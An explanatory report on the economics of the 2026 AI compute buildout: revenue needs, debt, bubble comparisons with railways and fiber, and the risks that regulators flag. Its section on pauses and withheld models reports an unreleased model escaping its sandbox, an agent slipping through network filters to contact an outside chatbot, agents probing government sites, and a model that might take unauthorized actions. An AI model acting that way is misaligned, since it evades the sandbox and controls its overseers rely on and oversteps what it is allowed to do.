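An AI lab can spend customer revenue and venture funding on the same chips, but only the revenue comes from customers, who pay for work that AI does now and can judge the result. Venture investors pay for a share of profits that may come in ten years, and they can make money sooner by selling their shares to someone more optimistic.

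Funding from investors can also stop more suddenly than revenue from customers. An insurer that uses an agent to process claims would have to reorganize its work before it could cancel, while an investor only has to decline the next funding round, and investors tend to do that together. If the labs had relied on customer revenue alone, Anthropic could probably have kept renting most of its compute in late 2026, but OpenAI would have had to cut its spending drastically.

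This would not happen immediately, because both labs have large cash reserves. Chip sales could stay high long after investors lost interest, so they are a slow and weak signal of trouble.

### Debt

The biggest buyers are borrowing more to finance AI because their yearly cash flow no longer always covers the cost of data centers. The large hyperscalers sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their annual average over the previous five years. Amazon's free cash flow was negative in the year to September 2026, so it had to borrow or draw on its savings.

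Nvidia has borrowed too, selling $25 billion of bonds in June 2026 at effective interest rates between 4.4% and 5.7%. This raised its total debt from $8.5 billion in January to $33.4 billion. Over the same half-year, it bought $42.4 billion of other companies' shares and almost $40 billion of its own. Bondholders therefore helped pay for its investments, though Nvidia could have avoided borrowing by buying back fewer shares.

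Pension funds, insurers and ordinary bond funds hold most of the hyperscalers' bonds. These bonds are fairly safe, because a company like Microsoft can repay its debts with income from Office and ordinary cloud computing even if its AI data centers earn less than expected. Lending to a single data center or a neocloud is riskier.

Meta bears much of the risk of the loan for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, although it did not take out the loan itself. In October 2025, Meta put the project into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. The venture borrowed about $27 billion, mostly from clients of the bond manager PIMCO. Meta rents the site and has promised to compensate the investors if it leaves early and the site is worth too little.

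Neoclouds borrow from banks and from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The lenders usually have a claim on the chips and on the rent that customers have agreed to pay. Apollo and KKR, two of Nvidia's partners in the $500 billion platforms, each own a large life insurer, so some of the money behind such loans comes from people saving for retirement. An insurer's owners would take the first losses, and policyholders would be at risk only if the losses bankrupted the insurer.

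If an AI lab becomes ten times as valuable, its shareholders get ten times their money, but the company that financed its data center gets only the agreed interest. Lenders therefore have good reason to insist on guarantees, and their willingness to lend with Nvidia's backing is weak evidence that they expect the project to pay for itself. A loan to a neocloud without a guarantee, a hyperscaler as tenant or an unusually high interest rate would be much stronger evidence.

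## Does the spending depend on AI becoming much more capable?

Anthropic's accounts suggest that AI labs can earn money from their existing models without building better ones. But companies plan to spend so much by 2030 that wider use of late-2026 AI would probably not cover it. To recover that money, they will probably need agents that people can leave to work unchecked. Such agents would fall short of AGI, but they would be more capable than the AI most businesses had in 2026.

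The invented insurer shows how one of these two claims can be true while the other is false. Its agent saves $30 a year more than it costs, and would still do so if no lab ever trained another model. But if the cloud company builds nine more data centers, labs can fill them only with nine more insurers that have claims to sort, or with an insurer that also hands over its underwriting, phone calls and accounts. If the agent isn't good enough for those jobs, the nine data centers may stand empty even though the insurer still saves $30 a year.

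### How much revenue does the buildout need?

In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote that a 10% return on AI investment could require $650 billion of revenue a year, equivalent to $35 a month from every iPhone user. The figure came from the bank's November 2025 research. JPMorgan has since raised its estimate of worldwide AI spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

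The $650 billion looks too small even for the lower total. Suppose two thirds of the money buys chips that last six years and the rest buys buildings that last fifteen, as in the one-gigawatt example above. An owner who wants a 10% return has to collect about 20% of the cost every year, plus 5% for running costs. On $5.1 trillion, that comes to nearly $1.3 trillion a year. J.P. Morgan presumably assumed the equipment would last longer.

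The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to support more than $500 billion a year of data center investment, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. Bain expected AI to need up to 200 gigawatts of additional computing capacity by then. OODA Loop's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* reports Bain's estimate that the industry would still be $800 billion short even if American companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and put everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research into new data centers.

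Bain's figures imply four dollars of revenue for each dollar of yearly investment. At that ratio, the $1.3 trillion that Kress expected hyperscalers to spend in 2027 would need $5.2 trillion of revenue. The ratio is probably too strict for a boom, when companies build well ahead of their sales. Still, spending has grown much faster than Bain expected.

The newsletter writer dcahn (2026) uses a simpler method in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He doubles a year's spending on data centers, assuming that cloud companies and AI companies together keep half of what customers pay as their margin. For 2026 this gives $1.5 trillion in revenue needed over the equipment's whole life. If hyperscalers spend what Kress expected in 2026 and 2027 and then hold their spending at $1.3 trillion a year through 2030, they will spend $6 trillion in five years. Doubling that and spreading it over six years gives $2 trillion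 in revenue needed each year.

The table compares these sums with the $130 billion in combined annualized revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI had in autumn 2026. The last column shows how fast that revenue would have to grow over four years.

| Basis | Spending to recover | Revenue needed per year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | About $5.1 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion | 50% |
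| The same spending, with six-year chips and running costs | About $5.1 trillion through 2030 | $1.3 trillion | 78% |
| Bain | Over $500 billion a year by 2030 | $2 trillion | 98% |
| dcahn's method with Kress's forecasts | $6 trillion from 2026 to 2030 | $2 trillion | 98% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two labs, because other companies also earn money from AI data centers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power and finances, estimates that at the end of 2025 the leading labs combined, including Google's and Meta's, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to bring in only half of the $2 trillion, their revenue would need to grow by 67% a year.

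Forecasts of AI investment are not evidence that this revenue will come. Goldman Sachs projects that yearly AI investment will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The bank bases this on analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales and does not try to forecast customer demand for AI.

### Could today's models bring in that much?

The labs have recently grown faster than any row of the table requires. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion ten months later. But to reach $2 trillion, the labs would have to keep nearly doubling their revenue from a much larger base, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing by November. Anthropic also grew while its models were improving, so its record doesn't show how fast a lab could grow without better models.

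J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote in January that only 17% of American firms reported using AI. If the other 83% spent as much per firm as those already using it, and the rest of the labs' revenue grew in proportion, the total would rise from $130 billion to about $765 billion. That would cover J.P. Morgan's estimate but not the others. The $765 billion figure is also too optimistic, because a few very large buyers account for most spending on AI, and many of them have already bought it.

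Existing software budgets won't cover $2 trillion either. Large firms spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 a year on software for each employee. If companies spent another $3,500 per employee on AI, it would take 570 million employees for the labs to reach $2 trillion, more than three times the number of people who work in the United States. Most of the money would therefore have to come from what companies now pay people, or from products they couldn't make before.

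This is roughly what Huang expects. The chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If Nvidia really ran 4 million agents, it alone would use between 2% and 12% of that capacity.

dcahn's method implies that customers would have to pay about $930 billion a year for data centers built through 2027. If that many agents ran day and night, customers would pay about 60 cents to $3.20 an hour for each. This ignores the chips that labs need for training, but an agent would cost far less than a programmer even at twice the price.

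Finding enough work for the agents is harder. They would work as many hours as 150 million to 790 million full-time employees. At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, engineers were already struggling to review the code agents wrote, and no company could hire enough reviewers for a workforce of that size. Agents could use the data centers' full capacity only if people no longer had to check most of their work.

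Some of the revenue growth could come from better tests and reorganized companies, without any improvement in the models. Businesses usually take years to learn how to use a new technology, so today's models could probably bring in several times their 2026 revenue. But the owners of the data centers don't have many years, because the chips they bought in 2026 may be worth little by 2032.

Falling prices make the target harder to reach. The industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If agent capacity grew 4.6-fold again and customers used all of it, revenue would not double if the price of an agent's work fell by more than 57%. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so there was no glut then.

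### What do the labs do with their compute?

Labs have used much of their compute to develop their next models. They would use nearly all of it to serve customers if they thought today's models were good enough. In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI collected from news reports. Inference was 31% of the total. At Anthropic in 2025 it was about 40%, based on Epoch AI's figures of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training.

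Inference has probably grown as a share of the total since then, and 22V Research assumed that inference used half of Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, when it had $6 billion of revenue. If so, OpenAI had about a third of its revenue left after paying for inference.

Frontier AI labs spend most of their development money on experiments, because nobody has yet shown them which ideas will work. At the three companies Epoch AI compared, including OpenAI, the final training runs for released models used only a small share of research and development compute.

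This complicates Huang's claim that more compute would produce more profitable tokens. A lab that lacks the compute to serve its customers could get more immediately by moving machines off training. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for its new GPT-6 Astra was so high, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was still training new models at the time. It evidently thought the next model was worth more than those subscriptions, although heavy users on a flat monthly fee may not have been very profitable.

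Competition is one reason labs keep training models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If a lab stopped improving its models, a free model could soon do the same work. Customers might not leave immediately. PitchBook argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but that switching costs last longer because companies build Anthropic's programming tools into their own systems.

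If *all* progress stopped, the labs would lose most of their margins, because open models would catch up and competition would push the price of a token down towards the cost of producing it. Somebody would still have to run the open models, so data center owners could keep collecting rent, but they would suffer because labs would no longer need the machines they used for training. If that was half of the labs' compute, it would come onto the market within months and might end the shortage that keeps rents high. So if Huang were right that no further milestone mattered, and the labs acted on it, Nvidia could lose a large part of its sales.

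The labs don't publish how capable a model their revenue forecasts assume, but Anthropic's prospectus contains a strong hint. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that the company's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The warning may be overstated, because a prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, but a company that expected to rely on its current models for revenue would be unlikely to make this its plan.

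Anthropic's existing contracts require less spending than that plan suggests. According to Sacra, about $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments falls due before 2031. With $69.8 billion due in the first year, the rest averages about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in yearly revenue, two and a half times what it had in October. It could plausibly reach that with modestly better models and more customers.

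OpenAI has promised to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year, but its annualized revenue is about $50 billion. The company therefore depends much more on AI improving, or on persuading a billion people to pay for what most of them now get free.

### Huang's own statements about AGI

On Nvidia's August call, Huang called milestones such as AGI "kind of senseless", but in the same answer he said that AI had already reached AGI for many tasks and predicted that demand would rise further as agents spread. Earlier on the call, Kress had more explicitly attributed frontier labs' revenue partly to growing intelligence, saying that for them "more compute means more and more intelligence, more users, and more revenue".

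On 6 September, eleven days after the call, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026). He added that another 400,000 chips were coming online next.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone who thinks AGI is already here can also say that investors should stop waiting for it. But researchers don't agree on what AGI means, so we can't tell from Huang's declaration whether AI is capable enough to create the demand to fill the data centers. Right after celebrating one model, he also announced four times as many chips. That increase makes sense only if the chips will produce something better or serve many more people.

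OpenAI's revenue is more informative. It grew quickly in the third quarter, helped by GPT-6, and then stopped growing. If GPT-6 Astra was AGI, AGI was not enough to keep OpenAI's revenue growing for even a quarter. GPT-6 did bring in customers, though, which suggests that OpenAI's growth depends on releasing more good models.

### The case for betting on progress

AI has improved quickly, so the need for better AI is a less serious weakness than it would be if progress had stopped. As recently as January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote that many leading models lost money on each interaction. By the second quarter, Anthropic was making an operating profit. dcahn, who has questioned the spending since 2023, accepts that AI programming tools have given the industry a clearer way to earn the money back. He attributes the faster spending of 2026 to agents that can work on long tasks.

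METR's pilot also found that people worked 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. If models keep improving at close to that pace, a forecast based on what agents could do in late 2026 will soon be out of date. An investor who assumed in 2023 that models would not improve would have been badly wrong, and it would be strange to make the same assumption now.

However, AI's improvement partly depends on the spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that more compute has driven much of AI's progress, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more capital. The largest labs now plan infrastructure that costs far more than they earn. Judging by Anthropic's experience, Epoch thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But if investors became less willing to fund the labs, the labs could afford less training, and progress might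 slow when they most needed it.

AI also has to improve soon enough to justify the spending. JPMorgan expects the industry to borrow $4.1 trillion for the buildout. At 6% interest, a one-year delay would cost about $250 billion in interest on the full amount, nearly twice the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even if AI does transform most office work by 2035, that could come too late to help much if a company's chips wear out in 2032.

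Even if progress comes on time, competition may pass most of the gain from labs and data center owners to their customers. The bet on further progress is reasonable, but it depends on AI improving quickly and on the companies paying for it keeping enough of the benefit.

### Pauses and withheld models

A lab may also train a better model and then decide that it isn't safe to sell. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

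The September pause began after an agent found a gap in the network filters of its training sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the developer service kept running, so the pause did not interrupt sales.

An eleven-day pause in training is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic had left half of its compute idle for that long in the third quarter, the unused machines would have cost it about $590 million, or about 3% of the quarter's revenue. A lab with more demand than it can serve may even earn more during a short pause, by using its training machines to serve customers.

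Long or frequent pauses would be more expensive, because they delay the models whose revenue is supposed to pay for the data centers. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Abandoning a training run also adds to the cost, because the lab has to pay for the same stage of training twice.

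Later in September, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen slightly short of the company's standard. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model was better at sticking with a task until it was done, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorized. The delay may be one reason OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November.

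OpenAI's reason for delaying its model matters more than the length of the delay. Huang expects companies to leave millions of agents running in the background, and those agents must be persistent to be useful. But an agent that gets around obstacles when nobody is watching may also get around restrictions its owner set deliberately. The persistence that would create demand for the data centers is thus closely related to the behavior that caused the delay.

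On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. A lab earns nothing from outside customers on a model it withholds, however capable the model is, and it still has to pay for its compute. The money isn't necessarily wasted, because the lab's own researchers can use the model to write code or design the next one.

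Labs can also release a model to only some customers. Sacra reports that Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is widely available with stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved cybersecurity and life-sciences users. The restricted version brings in some revenue from abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release to everyone, though from far fewer buyers.

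Safety rules also reduce sales of released models. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It would lose much of that revenue if it enforced its rules perfectly. A serious accident could cost far more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

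Anthropic's shareholders can't assume that it will always choose the profitable option, because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would slow down by itself, however, and reads the prospectus as saying that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Sam Altman discussed a similar joint pause with OpenAI's staff in September.

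A joint pause would stop the participating labs from overtaking one another, but it wouldn't reduce what they owe for compute. It also wouldn't hold back developers of open models, who need only about four months to catch up, unless they joined too.

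## Can AI be useful and the spending still be a bubble?

Yes, because Huang's claim is about what AI earns now, and the spending is a bubble if later earnings don't justify what investors have already paid. Britain's railways in the 1840s and the fiber-optic networks of about 2000 were both useful, and their traffic kept growing through the crash, but many of their investors lost most of their money. AI companies in 2026 are in a stronger position, with larger profits and little idle capacity, but much of what they are buying may be obsolete within a few years.

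### British railways in the 1840s

The best of Britain's early railways paid dividends of about 10% a year on the money shareholders had put in. Investors assumed that new lines would do as well, much as Huang assumes that more compute will bring more profit. About 2,000 miles of track were open in 1844, and Parliament authorized more than 8,000 more between 1845 and 1847. The historian Andrew Odlyzko estimates that railway building took about 7% of Britain's national income in 1847.

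Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, according to an index by the economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner. By the spring of 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value, leaving them well below their early 1843 level.

Companies never built about a third of the authorized railway miles. Little of the track they did build stood idle, but many of the new lines competed for the same passengers or served places with few passengers. The network roughly tripled by the end of 1850, while traffic grew more slowly and each mile earned less.

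Campbell found that investors judged the railways' dividends well over the short term but failed to foresee the later fall. The profits of 1845 were real, but investors wrongly assumed that a much larger network would earn money at the same rate.

Many of them had also promised more than they could pay. A buyer put down a small deposit on a share and owed the rest in installments, whenever the company asked for them. Companies were still demanding these payments in 1847, when a bad harvest and a financial crisis had made money scarce.

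Passengers and businesses that shipped goods by rail gained the most in the end. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that without railways, national income in England and Wales would have been 7% to 11% lower in 1865. Very little of that gain went to shareholders who had bought at the peak.

### Fiber around 2000

American telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in the five years after a 1996 law opened their industry to competition. They often justified the spending by saying that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the rate the companies claimed, but eightfold if it doubled once a year.

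Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colors of light down one strand of fiber, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. By one widely quoted estimate from 2002, carriers were using less than 3% of the fiber they had laid. That figure exaggerates the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it.

The price of long-distance capacity fell by about 90% on some routes. The Nasdaq share index, which included many telecom and internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

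An owner who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make a profit. Internet users benefited, as did companies like Google and Netflix, which needed cheap capacity to deliver video. The optimists had been right that people would want the fiber, but wrong about how soon and at what price.

### How AI compares

| | British railways | Telecom fiber | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | About 7% of national income in 1847 | About 1% of US output a year for five years | Five hyperscalers' spending equals about 2.5% of US output |
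| Fall in share prices | About two thirds | 78% for the Nasdaq | No lasting fall in the United States by early December |
| Unused capacity | About a third of authorized miles never built | More than 97% of fiber unused in 2002 | Installed chips fully rented, some others waiting for power |
| Life of the main asset | Decades | Decades | Perhaps three to six years |

The AI percentage is rough, since hyperscalers spend some of the money abroad or on things other than AI. On that measure, the $1.3 trillion that Kress expected for 2027 would be about 4% of US output. 樊志菁 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the US Federal Reserve also thinks AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom of the 1990s.

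Nvidia's profits set today apart from 2000 less than they seem to, because Cisco, which sold network equipment, was also very profitable until its customers stopped buying. The hyperscalers' profits matter more, because these companies are paying for the data centers. In May, bankers and investors at a New York Fed (2026) meeting distinguished the hyperscalers from companies that work only on AI. A hyperscaler can survive a bad investment in AI by relying on its other businesses, which few of the new fiber companies could have done.

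The shortage of computing capacity is the best argument that AI is different from the telecom boom. Telecom companies built networks for traffic that had not arrived, while cloud companies in late 2026 were turning customers away. But the shortage shows only that there was too little capacity at the time, and a lot more was under construction.

Brian Judge argues on interest.co.nz that AI investment, unlike railways or fiber, does not leave durable assets behind, because chips are about half the cost of a data center and are effectively unusable after three to five years. Because chips are short-lived, a glut would shrink fairly quickly if owners stopped replacing them, whereas unused fiber kept prices low for years. But whoever bought a bankrupt data center would get much less for their money.

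Judge overstates the point, because the buildings and power connections can last for decades. Judge has a stronger case in warning that the chips may lose value faster than borrowers repay their loans. Adrian (2026) raised the same concern at a European Central Bank forum, and said that some of the largest technology companies were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets.

### Are shares as expensive as in 2000?

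Investors often compare share prices with the profits that analysts expect over the next year. The result is the forward price-to-earnings ratio:

forward ratio = share price ÷ expected profit per share over the next year

The S&P 500's ratio of share prices to expected profits was about 25 when the market peaked in March 2000. The Federal Reserve reported in November that the ratio had fallen over the past year because analysts expected higher profits, but was still above its historical median. The extra return investors could expect for the risk of holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range.

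The comparison with 2000 is weaker for individual companies. In early October, Nvidia traded at $238 a share, about 22 times its yearly profit per share at the third-quarter rate. Cisco traded at well over 100 times its profit per share at the peak in 2000.

This measure is reliable only if the profits last. Suppose a chipmaker earns $5 a share and its shares cost $110, or 22 times profit. If its customers cut their orders and its profit falls to $2 a share, the same $110 is 55 times profit. Railway shares also looked reasonably priced in 1845 when compared with profits that did not last.

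The industry's profits also look better during a building boom, because a chipmaker reports its whole profit at the sale while its customer spreads the cost over several years. Some companies' net profits also include gains on their shares in AI labs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank (ECB) pointed out such gains at Alphabet and Amazon, which both own part of Anthropic.

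A second measure, developed by the economist Robert Shiller, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so one unusually good year has little effect on it. Shiller's ratio for the S&P 500 peaked at 44 in December 1999 and was back to about 40 by late 2025.

Shiller's ratio has the opposite weakness. If companies have become permanently more profitable, a ten-year average of their earnings makes their shares look too expensive. Nvidia now earns more in three days than it did in a whole year in 2016, so its profits from then are almost useless for judging what it is worth today.

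The two measures differ mainly in whether they assume recent profits will last. Investors in 2000 paid very high prices for companies with small profits or none. In 2026 they are paying more ordinary multiples of very large profits, so the greater danger is that the profits will fall.

### The main positions in 2026

Slok (2026), in a paper for the same ECB forum, argued that demand for AI compute is unlikely to reach a ceiling as demand did in earlier building booms. Slok's reasons were that AI has uses in every part of the economy and that demand for the infrastructure behind such technologies tends to outgrow supply. On this view, there may be no bubble.

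The fiber boom is a strong objection. Demand for internet capacity has also had no obvious ceiling, but it came too late and at too low a price for the companies that built the networks. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, one of the firms that agreed to help Nvidia raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. But he has not always defended AI shares. In July 2025 he wrote that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the ten largest had been in the 1990s.

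Shares can be too expensive even if demand is real. Sam Altman took roughly this position in August 2025, when he said that investors were overexcited about AI but that it was also the most important development in a long time. Share prices can also fall while spending plans stay high. China's technology-heavy STAR 50 index fell about 40% from its midyear peak by late October 2026, Sterling reports, while four large American companies still planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. If American shares fell as far, spending might fall too, because those companies are placing the orders.

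In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called AI an "industrial bubble" but said that society would still benefit from the inventions after investors had lost their money. The economic historian Carlota Perez has described a similar pattern across two centuries, in which investors overbuild a new technology, a crash follows, and the technology then spreads through the economy. Her pattern is based on only a handful of cases, and companies that fail in the crash don't benefit from the recovery.

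Others worry that a crash would hurt people who never invested in AI. Judge describes a feedback loop in which rising share prices encourage capital spending, which raises share prices further. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, sees complexity and financial innovation as the Federal Reserve's new challenge. Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a crash as large as the one after 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. A loss of that size would make many people spend less, whether or not AI worked.

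Bezos and Gopinath could both be right. Railways caused ruin in the 1840s and had made Britain richer by the 1860s.

### What the official reports warn about

Central banks and the IMF have mostly warned about how companies finance AI and have not called the technology useless. In October, the IMF named a fall in AI-related asset prices as one of three main risks, alongside rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. It also said the profits of the main AI companies had so far eased the pressure on share valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026).

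The IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, in which suppliers and other backers provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). If a company that received the money gets into trouble, forecasts of that revenue fall, and so does the value of the shares and debt that depend on it.

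In November, the Federal Reserve looked closely at AI financing for the first time. It found that seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than $1 trillion of this is leases that have not started yet. The rest is guarantees and contracts under which a company must pay whether or not it uses what it ordered.

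The ECB counted more than $4 trillion a few days later, using a different method and a sample that included Anthropic. Such totals include payments due many years from now at full value, and companies will get computing power for much of the money, so the totals are not estimates of losses. The ECB's total could also count a data center twice if Anthropic has promised to rent it from Amazon and Amazon has promised to rent it from a developer.

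Like the installments that railway shareholders owed, these obligations cost little at the start of a boom and fall due whether or not it lasts. The ECB warned that if earnings disappointed, companies would gradually have to recognize the full debt on their balance sheets, which would hurt their credit ratings.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. But it also found that recent market swings had done little damage elsewhere and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned about late profits earlier that month, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If a company has loan repayments due,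 late profits can do as much harm as no profits.

The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* discusses how AI might change long-term growth and the interest rate that keeps an economy in balance. The Bank of England notes that AI investment may itself be pushing interest rates up by increasing the demand for capital. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, so the boom may be making AI companies' share prices harder to justify.

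Financial professionals have become more worried too. The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 of them in September and October, and 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. But some meant AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure overstates how many fear a bubble.

### How a downturn would spread

If a hyperscaler decided it had built enough and cut its spending by $100 billion a year, Nvidia would lose about $67 billion in sales at Huang's prices, and with it about $50 billion of gross profit. In late 2026 the cut would have done little harm, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Once the shortage is over, nobody would buy them at the same price.

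A hyperscaler that needs less compute would probably also stop renting from neoclouds when its contracts end. The neoclouds would then have to find new tenants, and rents would fall for everyone whose contract was up for renewal.

If a neocloud owns the $60 billion, one-gigawatt data center described earlier and borrowed $42 billion of the cost over six years at 8% interest, it owes its lenders about $9.1 billion a year.

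| Change in rent | Yearly rent | Left after $3 billion of running costs | Left for each dollar owed to lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $1.65 |
| Falls 20% | $14.4 billion | $11.4 billion | $1.25 |
| Falls 30% | $12.6 billion | $9.6 billion | $1.06 |
| Falls 40% | $10.8 billion | $7.8 billion | $0.86 |

After a 30% fall, the neocloud can still barely pay. Its lenders probably wouldn't finance another data center, and they would be wary even of similar companies in better shape. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that opaque financing can make selloffs worse because investors struggle to tell where the risk is. Some would sell everything connected with AI to be safe.

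Without loans, neoclouds cannot order chips, so Nvidia's sales would fall again. Nvidia might also have to pay out on its guarantees while it had less money to invest in labs. The labs would then rent less compute, and rents would fall further. Lucent's customers failed together in much the same way. All this could happen with each company acting sensibly and none changing its mind about whether AI is useful.

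The damage could reach other businesses through lenders. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lending funds hold the riskier debt of data center developers. Vamvakidis and Wu describe how lending funds that have promised money on demand could run short if many borrowers asked for it at once, and would then lend less to companies. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and related borrowers, including utilities. Much of this is probably safe, since it includes loans to some of the world's richest companies.

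Households and construction workers would suffer even if no lender failed. People with shrinking pension funds tend to spend less, and the economy would lose the growth that had come from building data centers.

### What would stop it

Falling compute rents could limit the downturn by attracting new customers. If rents drop by 30%, customers have to use about 43% more compute to restore total revenue. Compute use was growing so fast in 2026 that this might take less than a year, but it would take much longer if rents fell because businesses had found AI disappointing.

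Companies with plenty of cash could buy failed data centers cheaply, just as Global Crossing's buyer got its network cheaply. That would keep the machines running and limit how far their price fell. The original owners and some of their lenders would still lose money, and the new owners could afford to charge less than their rivals.

Long contracts would also slow the fall in rents, unless a tenant as large as OpenAI failed. Its contracts would then all end at once, and the data centers it rents would come onto the market together.

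The damage from an AI crash would depend largely on the amount of borrowing. Shareholders bore much of the loss when technology shares crashed after 2000, and the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. The crash of 2008 did far more harm because banks and other lenders had borrowed heavily against bad mortgages. In late 2026, AI was closer to the 2000 case because hyperscalers had paid for much of their equipment out of their own cash flow, but their growing debts were moving it toward the 2008 case.

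Banks could probably absorb a moderate shock. In the IMF's adverse scenario, global banks stay resilient overall, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets fall below regulators' capital requirements, up from 18% a year earlier. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that regulators make banks hold more capital against their exposure to AI and private credit, and limit how concentrated that exposure can be.

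Governments and central banks would find it harder to help than they did after 2000. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, but in late 2026 it was raising them to fight inflation. Vamvakidis and Wu also note that high public debt and borrowing costs leave governments much less room to support the economy than in earlier crises.
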